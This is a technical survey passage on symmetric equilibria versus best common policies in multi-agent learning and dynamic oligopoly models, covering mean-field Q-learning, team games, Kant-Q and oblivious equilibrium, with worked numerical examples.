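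Suppose a firm's rival runs a program that reads the firm's policy and moves its own output by $\kappa$ for every unit the firm moves. A selfish firm then follows $J_1 + \kappa J_2$, which lies between the two derivatives when $0 < \kappa < 1$. The common output settles at $12/(3+\kappa)$, which falls from 4 to 3 as $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study players whose actions may depend on each other's parameters. For symmetric games with two players and two actions, they derive the exact strength of coupling at which selfish gradient ascent turns from defection towards cooperation.

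Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns 0. If a change in one player's probability of cooperating changes the other's by $\kappa$ times as much, selfish learners who start from mutual defection begin to cooperate once $\kappa$ exceeds 1/4 and cooperate fully once it reaches 2/3.

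### Mean-field games and mean-field control

Both solutions have counterparts in models with a very large number of players, where each player responds only to the distribution $\mu$ of the others over states. In a mean-field game, a player takes $\mu$ as given and chooses its best policy, and in equilibrium that policy generates $\mu$ when everyone uses it. Lasry and Lions and, independently, Caines and colleagues introduced these games in the mid-2000s. In mean-field control, a single planner chooses one policy for the whole population. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (2023) contrasts the two through a representative player who changes its policy: in the game the population stays the same, and in the control problem everyone switches with that player. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*,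 write the relation as

$$J^{\text{control}}(\alpha) = J^{\text{game}}(\alpha;\, \mu^\alpha),$$

where $\mu^\alpha$ is the distribution that results when everyone uses $\alpha$. This is $J(p, p)$, with the others' policy replaced by the distribution it produces.

The equilibrium and the best common policy can differ even in an infinitely large population, where no single player affects anyone else. Suppose that the price is 12 minus the average output of infinitely many firms, and that producing $p$ costs $p^2/2$. A firm that produces $p$ while the average is $q$ earns $p(12 - q) - p^2/2$. In equilibrium every firm produces 6 and earns 18, while under the best common policy every firm produces 4 and earns 24. The gap arises because the firms together determine the price, even though no single firm can influence it. The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) discusses this comparison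 under the heading "price of anarchy" and notes that, by definition, the social optimum never gives a representative player less than the equilibrium does.

The standard way to compute the equilibrium also mirrors its definition. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a loop that solves a single-agent problem against a fixed population, lets the whole population use the solution, records the new distribution and repeats. An algorithm for the control problem must instead let the distribution respond while it compares policies. One method in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) perturbs the parameters that $N$ identical agents share and measures the change in their social cost, which includes both the policy's direct effect and its effect through the distribution. In the model studied there, this cost differs from the infinite-population cost by at most a constant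 divided by $N$.

Angiuli and colleagues found that one algorithm can produce either the equilibrium or the best common policy. It is a version of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run cost of each action in each state and corrects an entry after every step. The agent also estimates the distribution of the population from its own states alone, assuming that everyone else behaves as it does. The table and the distribution have separate learning rates. If the distribution changes much more slowly than the table, the agent learns its best reply to an almost fixed population, and the distribution then moves towards the one that this reply produces, which leads to the equilibrium. If the distribution changes much faster, it keeps up with the agent's own behaviour, so the agent evaluates each choice together with the population that would result from it, which leads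 to the best common policy.

The output example shows the two extremes. An agent that always takes its own latest output as its estimate of the average finds that producing $p$ earns $p(12 - p) - p^2/2$, which is highest at $p = 4$. An agent whose estimate barely changes while it tries different outputs ends up producing 6.

Learning rates alone cannot always do this. An update rule is at rest when both corrections are zero, whatever the learning rates. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of the rates with a toy rule for two numbers, $Q$ and $\mu$, which has two stable resting points. With a learning rate of 1 for $Q$ and 0.001 for $\mu$, the simulations ended at $Q = 1$, $\mu = 0$ from various starting points. With the rates reversed, they ended at $Q = \mu = 1/2$. The rates can only select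 between resting points that the rule already has, so a rule with only one cannot produce both solutions. For the control problem, both groups therefore use a modified Q-function, in which the immediate cost of an action in a state includes the distribution that would arise if everyone took that action there. An and colleagues also prove convergence for a range of fixed learning rates, but only to the set of resting points, so when there are several, the theorem does not determine which one the algorithm will reach.

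### In a team, the best common policy is an equilibrium

The conflict disappears in a team game, where all players receive the same payoff. A symmetric profile is locally optimal if no small change that all players make together raises the payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such profile in a team game is a Nash equilibrium, so no player gains from any deviation of its own, however large.

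Suppose, to the contrary, that one player could raise the team's payoff by $g$ by switching to action $a$. Let each of the $n$ players independently switch to $a$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that exactly one switches is about $n\varepsilon$, and the team then gains $g$, since by symmetry it doesn't matter which player it was. The probability that two or more switch is at most $n^2\varepsilon^2/2$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the expected gain outweighs any expected loss from those cases. A small change to the common policy therefore improves it, so the policy was not locally optimal.

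For example, suppose a team of ten players gains 1 if exactly one of them switches and loses 100 if more than one does. The team loses about 0.34 on average if each player switches independently with probability 0.01, but gains about 0.005 if that probability is 0.001.

Moving all $n$ copies slightly has $n$ times the effect of moving one, so $J_1 + J_2 = nJ_1$ and the two learning rules move in the same direction. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so if no small shift of probability helps, no large one does either. In the Cournot game, by contrast, $J_2$ measures the harm a firm does to its rival but doesn't bear itself.

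A symmetric equilibrium need not be the best common policy. Emmons and colleagues describe a variant of the taxi game in which both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis. The team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same group and 0 otherwise. If each taxi chooses a group by tossing a fair coin, neither can raise the team's expected payoff above one half by changing its policy alone. The coin tosses are therefore an equilibrium, but they are also the worst common policy.

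Their example with private information shows how a common policy that randomises can be an equilibrium. Two robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each robot privately knows whether it values the resource at 6 or at 4, with equal probability, and the team earns the value to whichever robot gets it. If both are cautious, one of them gets it at random. If exactly one is aggressive, that robot gets it, and if both are aggressive they destroy it. The best common policy is to be cautious when the value is 4 and aggressive with probability 1/6 when it is 6. A robot with the higher value then expects 5.5 from either choice, and one with the lower value prefers caution, so neither gains by deviating. The policy earns 5.04 on average, against 5 for constant caution and 5.25 for a plan in which only robot 1 is ever aggressive. (Emmons and colleagues put the common policy's payoff at 4.28, an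 arithmetic slip, since constant caution already does better.)

The theorem implies that once a team that shares parameters has trained to such an optimum, retraining one copy alone cannot help, and any improvement has to change at least two copies. But the theorem assumes finitely many actions and players who can always move a little probability onto any single one of them, which a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution cannot do. The proof also treats each player as choosing at random among complete plans, which may not be equivalent to randomising at every step if players forget what they knew. Finally, a neural network can get stuck at parameters that no small adjustment improves, even though a small change in the action probabilities would improve the result.

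The result also holds approximately. If the payoffs differ from those of an exact team game by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the team game's optimum. A policy profile close to that optimum is close to an equilibrium, with an error proportional to its distance from the optimum.

### Why coin tosses are fragile

A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only from deviations by one player. In the original taxi game, two fair coin tosses earn 1.5, and neither taxi can change that alone. If one taxi raises its probability of driving to work to $\tfrac12 + \delta$ while the other lowers its own to $\tfrac12 - \delta$, the expected payoff becomes $1.5 + 2\delta^2$. Any such pair of shifts, however small, raises the payoff and gives each taxi a reason to shift further in the same direction.

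This happens at mixed optima in general. Players who randomise are indifferent between the actions they use, so a shift by one of them alone does not change the payoff. But if the payoff depends on how their choices combine, some set of simultaneous shifts raises it. Emmons and colleagues prove that, barring certain ties, a locally optimal symmetric profile remains locally optimal under small asymmetric changes if and only if it is deterministic.

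In the example of the ten robots, the best common policy is for everyone to choose $a$, although one $b$ and nine $c$ would give a slightly higher payoff. This policy is stable. A robot that switches on its own reduces the payoff to 0. The better outcome requires all ten to leave $a$ at once. If each puts a probability of at most $\delta$ on its other actions, that happens with probability at most $\delta^{10}$, so no combination of small shifts can raise the expected payoff.

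To see how common the fragile case is, Emmons and colleagues generated random team games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each size, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −100 and 100. They searched each game for the best common policy 20 times, ten times with a standard optimiser and ten with a model of evolving populations. The best policy they found was mixed, and therefore fragile, in 36 to 60 percent of the games, depending on size. In games built so that the highest payoffs always come from players choosing the same action, the best policy they found was never mixed.

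They also measured how much the fragility could lower payoffs. They changed each player's payoffs separately, by a vanishingly small amount and in the most damaging way, and let all players switch to their best replies simultaneously. In this worst case, the average payoff fell by 56 to 90 percent, depending on the size of the game. Taxis that adjust gradually and in turn would instead move towards one of the asymmetric optima, where they earn more.

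A single search for the best common policy was unreliable. It succeeded in up to 93 percent of the smallest random games but in as few as 24 percent of the games in some larger classes. The best of ten runs succeeded at least 87 percent of the time, judged against the best of all 20 attempts because the true optimum was unknown.

### Learning only when everyone agrees

When players do not share a reward, a learner that aims for the best common policy must count the effect of all copies changing together. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this, aiming for John Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium, the action that each player would want everyone to take. This is the best common policy among those that do not randomise, but it is not an equilibrium in the sense used in this report.

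All agents see the same state. Each keeps its own Q-table, with one entry for each pair of a state and an action that all agents might take together. After each step, an agent observes its own reward, the next state and a "match bit", which is 1 if all agents took the same action. It updates its table only if the bit is 1.

The steps that survive this filter are samples from a single-agent problem in which choosing action $a$ in state $s$ means that everybody chooses $a$. By symmetry the expected reward is then the same for every agent; write it $r(s, \bar a)$. The optimal table $Q^*$ satisfies

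$$Q^*(s, \bar a) = r(s, \bar a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \bar a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s', \bar a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In ordinary independent learning, the value of an action shifts as the other agents learn. Here the other agents affect only how often an entry changes and not its expected target.

Like the earlier Bellman equations, the equation for $Q^*$ has exactly one solution. Dropping the unmatched steps does not bias the rest, because the actions determine the match bit before the reward and the next state are drawn. A 1994 theorem by John Tsitsiklis on Q-learning with irregular updates then implies that every agent's table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if every entry keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If each state has a unique best action, all agents eventually choose it. If two common actions tie for best, small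 errors may lead agents to choose different ones indefinitely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, two agents trained for 300,000 steps learned to always cooperate. Agents that learned independently from their own rewards always defected and earned 1 per round. Agents that learned independently from the average reward also cooperated, since cooperation is the dominant action for a team.

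The second test was a fishery. Each month, every agent asks for a catch of 0 to 50 tons, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's capacity of 20 tons per agent. Under the best common policy, each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, and the lake is full again a month later.

| Method | 5 agents: months survived, catch per agent | 200 agents: months survived, catch per agent |
|---|---|---|
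| Best common policy, computed exactly | 12, 120 | 12, 120 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12, 120 | 12, 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4, 50 | 1, 20 |
| Independent learning, own reward | 1, 20 | 1, 20 |
| Independent learning, average reward (best result) | 12, 113 | 5.4, 48 |

Kant-Q needs shared exploration to reach these numbers. The agents agree on a random seed beforehand and all take the same random action at every step, so the required training grows only very slowly with the number of agents. When agents explore independently, five of them try the same unfavoured action at once about once in a million visits to a state, and the training lasted a million steps. With 200 agents, the probability is around $10^{-241}$.

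But under shared exploration the match bit is always 1, so the update is ordinary Q-learning on one's own reward. The result for 200 agents therefore comes from the shared seed, not from the filter, and the comparison with independent learners also compares shared with separate exploration. When copies experiment together, selfish learning finds the best common policy for the same reason that the mean-field algorithm finds it when its estimate of the crowd updates quickly.

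Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q is vulnerable to defectors. A trained agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round against one that always defects, and it neither detects nor punishes the exploitation. Training against a defector does not reliably help, because the entry for mutual cooperation never changes from its random initial value. In their Prisoner's Dilemma that value lies between 0 and 1, while the entry for mutual defection would climb to 10, so the agent would end up defecting. If the initial values were above 10, it would keep cooperating.

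Because of the same weakness, the solution is not an MPE in general. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30 to each agent, while defecting forever against a cooperator is worth 50. In the fishery with five agents, following the common policy from a full lake is worth 100, but an agent that asks for 50 tons once and then returns to the common policy while the lake recovers gets at least 119.

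Even in a team, the best common policy is not always an equilibrium. The theorem of Emmons and colleagues concerns optima among policies that may randomise, but Kant-Q considers only deterministic policies. In the taxi game, the best deterministic common policy sends both taxis to the same passengers and earns 1, and either taxi could raise that to 2 by switching alone.

Requiring all agents to see the same state also excludes the industry model. Firms with different capacities would rarely take the same action, and a table of common actions cannot represent a policy that depends on a firm's own capacity. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the extension from common actions to common policies the main open problem.

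## Computing the equilibrium as the number of players grows

To find a symmetric equilibrium, rather than the best common policy, a program has to fill in the reduced table. With twenty firms and ten own states, that table has 69 million entries. Computing each entry requires averaging over the rivals' possible next states, and if each of the nineteen rivals can either gain a level or stay put, there are 524,288 combinations. Some researchers therefore compute values only for the states that an industry reaches. Others assume that each firm responds to the average state of the industry and ignores individual rivals.

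### Learning along one simulated path

Pakes and McGuire simulate a single industry for millions of periods and estimate firms' values as the simulation runs. Their program keeps a record for each industry structure it has visited. For a firm in state $i$ of structure $s$, the record holds $w(1; i, s)$, an estimate of what the firm will be worth next period if its investment succeeds, and $w(0; i, s)$, the corresponding estimate if it fails.

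1. Every active firm chooses the best action given these estimates. It leaves if the scrap value exceeds the value of staying. Otherwise it picks the investment $x$ that maximises $-x + \beta\,[\,p(x)\,w(1; i, s) + (1-p(x))\,w(0; i, s)\,]$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of success. A potential entrant compares the cost of entry with the estimated value of a new firm.
2. The program draws the result of each firm's investment, and a common shock that can lower every firm's state at once. Counting the firms in each state gives the next structure.
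3. For each firm, the program looks up the value $V$ of the position the firm would have reached with a success, and of the one it would have reached with a failure, given what its rivals drew. It averages these values into the record. If the simulation has visited the structure $h$ times before, the new estimate is $(h\,w + V)/(h+1)$.
4. The simulation moves to the next structure and repeats.

If the estimate after four visits is 20 and the fifth draw is worth 25, the new estimate is 21. The single draw in step 3 replaces the sum over all combinations of rivals' moves, so the time per step grows only in proportion to the number of active firms. The estimates are noisy, however, so the program needs a great many steps to average out the noise. Early draws are especially poor because they rely on early estimates, so Pakes and McGuire restart the averages several times before the final long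 run.

The method resembles Q-learning, but Q-learning stores a value for each action, so the learner must occasionally try unpromising actions to learn their values. Pakes and McGuire instead store a value for each outcome of the investment, success or failure. Spending more changes only the probability of success, which the firm knows, so a single draw of the rivals' moves updates both values and firms never need to experiment. The program also imposes exchangeability, because all firms in the same state share the same stored values and two firms with equal capacity therefore cannot learn different policies.

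Nobody has a general proof that the method converges. The proofs for Q-learning mostly cover a single decision-maker, for whom each update of the Bellman equation brings any two guesses of the value function closer together. With several firms, the values each firm is trying to learn change as its rivals' policies change. In practice, all of Pakes and McGuire's runs converged, while the older methods, which update the whole table in each iteration, sometimes failed to converge.

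The exit game shows how averaging can help. The older algorithm cycled forever between "both stay" and "both leave". Suppose instead that each duopolist keeps a running average $w$ of its simulated value next period if it stays, and that the simulation restarts with two firms whenever they leave. Staying beats the scrap value of 15 when $0.9\,w > 15$, that is, when $w$ is above 16.67. Both firms then stay, each draw is a duopoly value of about 16, and the average falls. Once $w$ drops below 16.67, both firms leave, each records the 30 it would have been worth as a monopolist had it stayed, and the average rises again. As the steps shrink, $w$ settles at 16.67. The draws can have that average only if the rival leaves in one round out of 21, which is the probability of leaving in the symmetric equilibrium.

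The estimates are therefore right, but the policies are wrong, because the two firms always leave in the same rounds of the simulation. In the equilibrium they randomize independently, and usually only one of them leaves. Private scrap offers would remove this problem, as they did for the older algorithm.

### What the path leaves out

Ericson and Pakes showed that in any equilibrium of their model the industry eventually enters a set of structures that it never leaves, called the recurrent class. The simulation also enters this class, and it visits each structure about as often as the industry itself would. Its estimates are therefore most accurate for the structures that matter most for predicting the industry's normal behaviour.

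The estimates may never move from their starting values in states outside the recurrent class. An MPE requires best replies in every joint state, so the algorithm computes only part of one, which describes what firms do if the industry starts inside the recurrent class. An economist studying a merger that creates an unusually large firm has to restart the simulation from the resulting industry structure. Models of collusion are harder still, because firms' behaviour depends on what would happen after deviations that never occur, and Pakes and McGuire note that the algorithm would have to sample those paths too.

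A structure may also go unvisited because firms' estimates are wrong. For example, if firms wrongly believe that expansion is worthless, they never expand and never find out. Starting with estimates that are too high avoids this. Firms then try anything that looks good and lower their estimates if the results are poor. An option that looks unattractive even at an inflated value really is unattractive. Pakes and McGuire set each firm's initial value to that of earning its current profit forever. This was above the true value in their examples, but it need not be in other models. For instance, a new firm with small profits and good prospects may be worth more than its current profit suggests.

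Their stopping rule turns this reasoning into a test. They prove that the estimates describe equilibrium play on a set of structures under three conditions:

- the firms' policies never lead out of the set;
- each estimate inside the set equals the exact expected value of next period's position;
- for structures just outside the set, which firms could reach but choose not to, the estimates are at least as high as in equilibrium.

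Every million steps, the program collects the structures visited since the last test and calculates each firm's value twice, once from the stored estimates and once by summing over all the rivals' possible moves. It stops when the two sets of values have a correlation above 0.995 and their averages differ by less than 1 percent, with each structure weighted by how often the simulation visited it. Because of the weights, a run can pass even if its estimates are poor at rarely visited structures.

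### Speed and accuracy

Pakes and McGuire tested the method on a model they had solved with the older method in 1994, in which firms invest in product quality. After 20 million steps, the average probability that an investment succeeds was 0.6403, compared with 0.6418 in the earlier solution. The average value of a firm was 12.40, compared with 12.39, and the correlation between the two sets of firm values was 0.9998.

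The number of active firms matched less well. Three firms were active in 58.3 percent of periods, compared with 61.9 percent in the earlier solution, and five firms in 6.3 percent, compared with 3.2 percent. Most of the first gap is simulation noise, since the share of periods with three firms had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across a hundred separate runs of the algorithm and 2.8 points across a hundred simulations of a single set of policies. The gap for five firms is almost four standard deviations. This may be because the earlier solution allowed at most six firms, while the new one sometimes had seven.

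They then enlarged the market so that it could support more firms. The last column of the table gives the total running times implied by their figures.

| Market size | Average number of active firms | Structures visited in the last million steps | Minutes per million steps | Minutes per test | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 21,300 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 30,500 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
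| 7 | 4.6 | 44,200 | 7.5 | 17 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 68,100 | 8.6 | 43 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 98,000 | 10 | 100 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 117,500 | 11 | 120 | 7.8 |

The number of visited structures grows much more slowly than the number of possible ones, because a larger market stops supporting industries with only a few firms. In the largest market, the program visited 0.4 percent of about 32 million possible structures. The new method needed about half the older method's computing time in the smallest market and 0.4 percent in the largest, by the most optimistic projection for the older method. Total hours vary irregularly because runs took between 9 and 28 million steps to pass the test, with no clear trend. The test is the bottleneck because it still sums over all combinations of rivals' moves. In the largest market, it took over ten times as long as the million steps it checked.

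The times come from a workstation of the early 1990s, so only their ratios still matter. Faster machines extend the approach to more firms but don't remove its limit, because an industry with hundreds of firms keeps producing structures that are new to the program.

### Reacting to the average industry

In a large industry, some firms grow while others shrink, and the changes may roughly cancel out. A firm could then do well knowing only its own state and the industry's long-run average state. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, call a policy based on only this information oblivious. In an oblivious equilibrium, every firm uses the same oblivious policy, that policy is best if the industry always stays at its average state, and the policy produces that average. New firms enter until the expected profit from entering is zero.

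The average number of firms at each quality level is easy to calculate. If five firms enter per period and each spends four periods at quality level 3 over its lifetime, that level has twenty firms on average. A program can therefore guess an average industry, solve one firm's decision problem given that industry, calculate the resulting average industry, and repeat. With twenty firms and 40 possible states for each, the policy has 40 entries instead of $3.8 \times 10^{16}$.

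The main theorem concerns the gain from deviation as the market grows. Let $m$ be the size of the market, $\tilde\mu$ the oblivious equilibrium policy for that size, and $V^{(m)}(x, s \mid \mu', \tilde\mu)$ the value of a firm in state $x$ that uses $\mu'$ while its rivals, in structure $s$, use $\tilde\mu$. Under the theorem's conditions,

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sup_{\mu'} V^{(m)}(x, s \mid \mu', \tilde\mu) - V^{(m)}(x, s \mid \tilde\mu, \tilde\mu) \,\Big] = 0$$

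for every own state $x$. The deviating firm may use any Markov policy, including one that tracks every rival. The expectation is over the structures that occur in the long run, so the theorem allows large mistakes in structures that almost never occur, whereas an MPE allows no mistakes anywhere.

The proof compares both values in the formula with the value a firm would have if the industry stayed at its average. In that case, a firm would gain nothing by tracking its rivals, so $\tilde\mu$ would be the best policy of any kind. A firm that tracks its rivals can therefore gain only because actual profits differ from profits at the average. The gain is at most the discounted sum of these differences, counted once for each of the two comparisons. The proof needs the theorem's most important condition to show that the differences disappear in large markets.

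### Dominant firms and light tails

A large number of firms is not enough. Suppose a firm can invest any amount $a$, which earns it $a(1-S) - a^2/2$, where $S$ is the share of its $N$ rivals that are active. Each rival is independently active with probability 1/2. An oblivious firm, which ignores $S$, invests 1/2 every period and earns 0.125 on average. A firm that observes $S$ invests $1-S$ and earns $1/(8N)$ more on average. The table shows this gain from tracking rivals, and the gain when the firm can only accept or reject a project that costs 1/2 and returns $1-S$.

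| Rivals | Gain from tracking, adjustable investment | Gain from tracking, all-or-nothing project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0125 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.00125 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.000125 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.0020 |
| One dominant rival and any number of small ones | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In the last row, $S$ is 1 when the dominant rival is active and 0 when it is not. Tracking this one firm doubles the profit from adjustable investment, however many small firms there are.

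The theorem gives no rate for the error, but the other rows show how it can depend on $N$. When the firm can adjust its investment smoothly, a small error in its estimate of the state of the industry reduces its payoff very little, and the gain from tracking falls in proportion to $1/N$. The all-or-nothing project is exactly on the borderline between investing and not investing, so every fluctuation in $S$ changes the right decision, and the gain falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the project cost 0.4, the oblivious firm would always invest, and with 1,000 rivals tracking them would be worth almost nothing. The $1/N$ error bound for mean-field control in the previous section is also specific to a particular model.

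Weintraub and colleagues exclude dominant firms with a light-tail condition. Let $g(x)$ be the largest proportional change in any firm's profit per unit change in the fraction of firms in state $x$. Usually $g$ rises with $x$, because large rivals matter more. Let $\tilde x$ be the state of a firm picked at random from the industry. The condition is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a size $z$ such that

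$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, g(\tilde x)\, \mathbf{1}\{\tilde x > z\} \,\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all market sizes } m.$$

In other words, firms above some size together have little influence on profits, and the same cutoff works in every market. In a standard model in which consumers choose between products by price and quality, $g(x)$ is proportional to $x^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ measures how much consumers care about quality. When $\theta$ is below 1, the condition holds if average quality stays bounded as the market grows.

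The condition can fail even if no firm is permanently dominant. Suppose that for every $k$, a fraction $1/k$ of firms has a quality of at least $k$. The probability that at least one of $N$ firms has a quality of $N$ or more is then about 63 percent, whether $N$ is a hundred or a million, and such a firm adds at least 1 to the industry's average quality. In *Industry dynamics*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2011) construct an industry whose quality distribution has a tail of this kind. The number of firms grows without limit as the market grows, but average quality keeps fluctuating at random, and the approximation fails.

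They also show that in many common models of large industries, any equilibrium with entry satisfies the light-tail condition. In these models, a firm's profit is its appeal to consumers divided by the total appeal of all firms. If the tail were heavy, the total would be infinite, every firm's profit would be zero, and no firm would pay to enter.

The theorem also assumes that shocks are independent across firms, because a recession that hits every firm does not average out. It covers only equilibria in which rare industry structures do not matter. For example, firms might all stay small because each fears that growth would set off an investment race. An oblivious equilibrium cannot represent this threat, and Weintraub and colleagues suggest that the concept in effect selects equilibria without collusion.

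### Error bounds for a particular industry

A limit theorem does not establish whether 50 firms are enough for the approximation to be accurate. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, calculate an upper bound on the gain from deviation for any given model by simulating the industry under the oblivious policy, without computing an MPE. Finding the oblivious equilibrium usually takes less than a minute, even with thousands of firms. They report that the approximation is often good with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens, and they extend the method to industry-wide shocks. Their first paper on the concept, *Oblivious Equilibrium*, already contained the idea of a bound for a fixed number of players.

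The number of firms is a poor guide to the approximation error. The 2008 paper mentions an example in which the approximation works well although the four largest firms hold almost the entire market, and another in which it fails until there are more than a thousand firms. The difference comes from how strongly firms affect each other's profits and investment. If a rival's size barely changes the return on a firm's investment, the firm loses little by ignoring even a very large rival.

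A small bound means that no firm can gain much by tracking its rivals if all other firms are oblivious. The policy is therefore an approximate equilibrium, and perhaps a realistic one if monitoring competitors costs firms money. It may still be far from some MPE, since the exact game may have several.

### Stationary equilibrium and decreasing returns

An economist can check the light-tail condition only after computing an equilibrium, because the condition concerns the equilibrium. Adlakha and colleagues look for conditions on the model that guarantee light tails in advance. In their model, which has infinitely many players, a stationary equilibrium is a policy $\mu$ and a distribution $f$ of players over states such that $\mu$ is the best policy if the distribution stays at $f$, and $f$ stays constant if everyone follows $\mu$. It is the infinite-population counterpart of an oblivious equilibrium,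 and Weintraub and colleagues (2011) prove that the two converge in large markets when tails are light.

If each player has finitely many possible states, a stationary equilibrium exists as long as payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous and players either can randomise or always have a unique best policy. With unlimited states it may not exist, because firms may want to grow forever and no distribution stays constant. Adlakha and colleagues rule this out by requiring, roughly, that the benefit of being one level higher disappears at high levels, and that firms at those levels tend to shrink if they choose only what is best for the current period. Every stationary equilibrium then has a light tail, and the gain from deviating to a policy that tracks rivals goes to zero as the number of players grows. Their result holds for almost every random draw of the initial population, not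 only on average, but it gives no rate of convergence either.

The conditions have a familiar economic interpretation. In the product-quality model, a firm's profit rises with $(x+1)^{\theta}$. If $\theta = 1/2$, moving from level 0 to level 1 adds 0.41 to this term, but moving from level 99 to level 100 adds only 0.05. Eventually the gain from another level no longer justifies the cost of investing, and depreciation returns the firm to a lower level. If $\theta$ is 1 or more, each level adds at least as much to this term as the one before. A firm may then keep growing, and a few firms may take over the market.

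Their second example lets firms learn from more advanced rivals. The chance of moving up a level depends on the firm's own investment plus a spillover of at most $\gamma \bar\zeta$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the spillover and $\bar\zeta$ is the largest weight that any rival can have. A firm whose effective investment is $e$ changes by $\alpha e/(1+\alpha e) - \delta$ levels per period on average, where $\delta$ is the probability of losing a level. If it invests nothing itself, $e$ is at most $\gamma\bar\zeta$, and the firm shrinks on average as long as

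$$\gamma < \frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)\,\alpha\,\bar\zeta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = \bar\zeta = 1$, the limit is 0.25. Above it, firms could drift upwards without investing because they raise one another. In a third example, firms' production costs fall with experience, and the condition is that very experienced firms forget faster than they learn. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an industry that violates them may still have a stationary equilibrium.

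### Tracking a few rivals or a few totals

*Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, 2015) lets every firm monitor a small set of dominant firms and treat the rest as a constant average. With three dominant firms and 40 possible states per firm, a small firm's table has 40 own states times 11,480 combinations of the dominant firms' states, or 459,200 entries, however many small firms there are. In the paper's computations, this equilibrium was often close to the MPE in concentrated industries where the ordinary oblivious equilibrium was not. Benkard and colleagues also derive error bounds for this equilibrium and point out that researchers often have to choose between an approximate equilibrium of a rich model and an exact equilibrium of a simpler one.

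Such a policy is still exchangeable if "dominant" describes a firm's state, such as being among the three largest. If the modeller instead chooses the dominant firms in advance and they keep the label whatever their size, the label identifies particular firms, and rivals can treat two firms of equal size differently.

Firms can also track a few totals, such as the sum of their rivals' capacities. Macroeconomic models often take this approach, following Krusell and Smith (1998), in which households forecast the economy from a few statistics of the wealth distribution. Weintraub and colleagues considered it for industries in 2008 but could not prove that it leads to behaviour close to an MPE. Firms that track only a total cannot forecast it exactly. Oblivious firms avoid this problem because they treat the industry as constant.

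### A comparison of methods

In *Approximation Methods for Large Dynamic Stochastic Games*, Courthoud (2021) solved one product-quality model exactly for three to nine firms and compared the solution with approximations. One approximation is a deliberately crude baseline in which each firm assumes that its next profit will last forever.

| Method | How it simplifies the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
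| Pakes–McGuire learning | Learns values only along a simulated path | More accurate than the baseline for firm values, medium speed |
| Oblivious equilibrium | Firms see only their own state | Slightly less accurate than the baseline for values, fastest after it |
| Continuous time | Only one firm's state changes at a time | Less accurate, medium speed |
| Random moves | One randomly chosen firm acts per period | Less accurate, medium speed |
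| Random order (Courthoud's proposal) | Firms act in turn, in an order they do not know | Most accurate, medium speed |
| Interpolation between sampled states | Solves a random sample of states exactly | Accuracy varies widely between runs, slow |
| Constrained optimisation | Fits a formula to sampled states | Accuracy varies widely between runs, slow |

The baseline estimated the value of a firm more accurately than most of the serious methods but predicted investment and exit badly, so accurate values are not enough. The random-order game was clearly the most accurate for these policies, followed at some distance by Pakes–McGuire learning and the oblivious equilibrium. The oblivious equilibrium did surprisingly well given that there were at most nine firms and that, in 70 percent of periods, a common shock lowered every firm's quality at once, which the 2008 theorem does not allow.

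The advantage of Courthoud's random-order game may not last in larger games. A firm in the exact game with $N$ firms has to average over $4^{N-1}$ possible futures, while a firm in the random-order game has to average over $4(N-1)!$, by Courthoud's count. With five firms, the random-order game has 96 futures to the exact game's 256, but with nine firms it has 161,280 to the exact game's 65,536. The continuous-time and random-moves games scale much better, with only 24 and 32 futures for nine firms, although they were less accurate in this range.

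The ranking also depends on the settings. Courthoud used a much looser stopping tolerance for the learning algorithm and the interpolation method than for the exact solution, and a stricter tolerance would have made both slower and probably more accurate. All errors are distances from one computed MPE, so if the model had a second MPE, a method that found it would look inaccurate.

### Neural networks and separate policies

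Recent work replaces the table with neural networks and checks the result afterwards, much as Pakes and McGuire do. *Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) studies a model by Reinhard Selten in which firms set prices over a fixed number of rounds. A firm with demand $D$ that charges $p$ sells $D - p$ units, and its demand next round changes by the average price minus its own price. If two firms both have a demand of 10 and charge 4 and 6, they sell 6 and 4 units, and their demands become 11 and 9. A firm whose demand falls below its unit cost has to leave the market, and the others take over its customers. Selten solved the model without these exits by hand in 1965, but no formula is known for the version with them.

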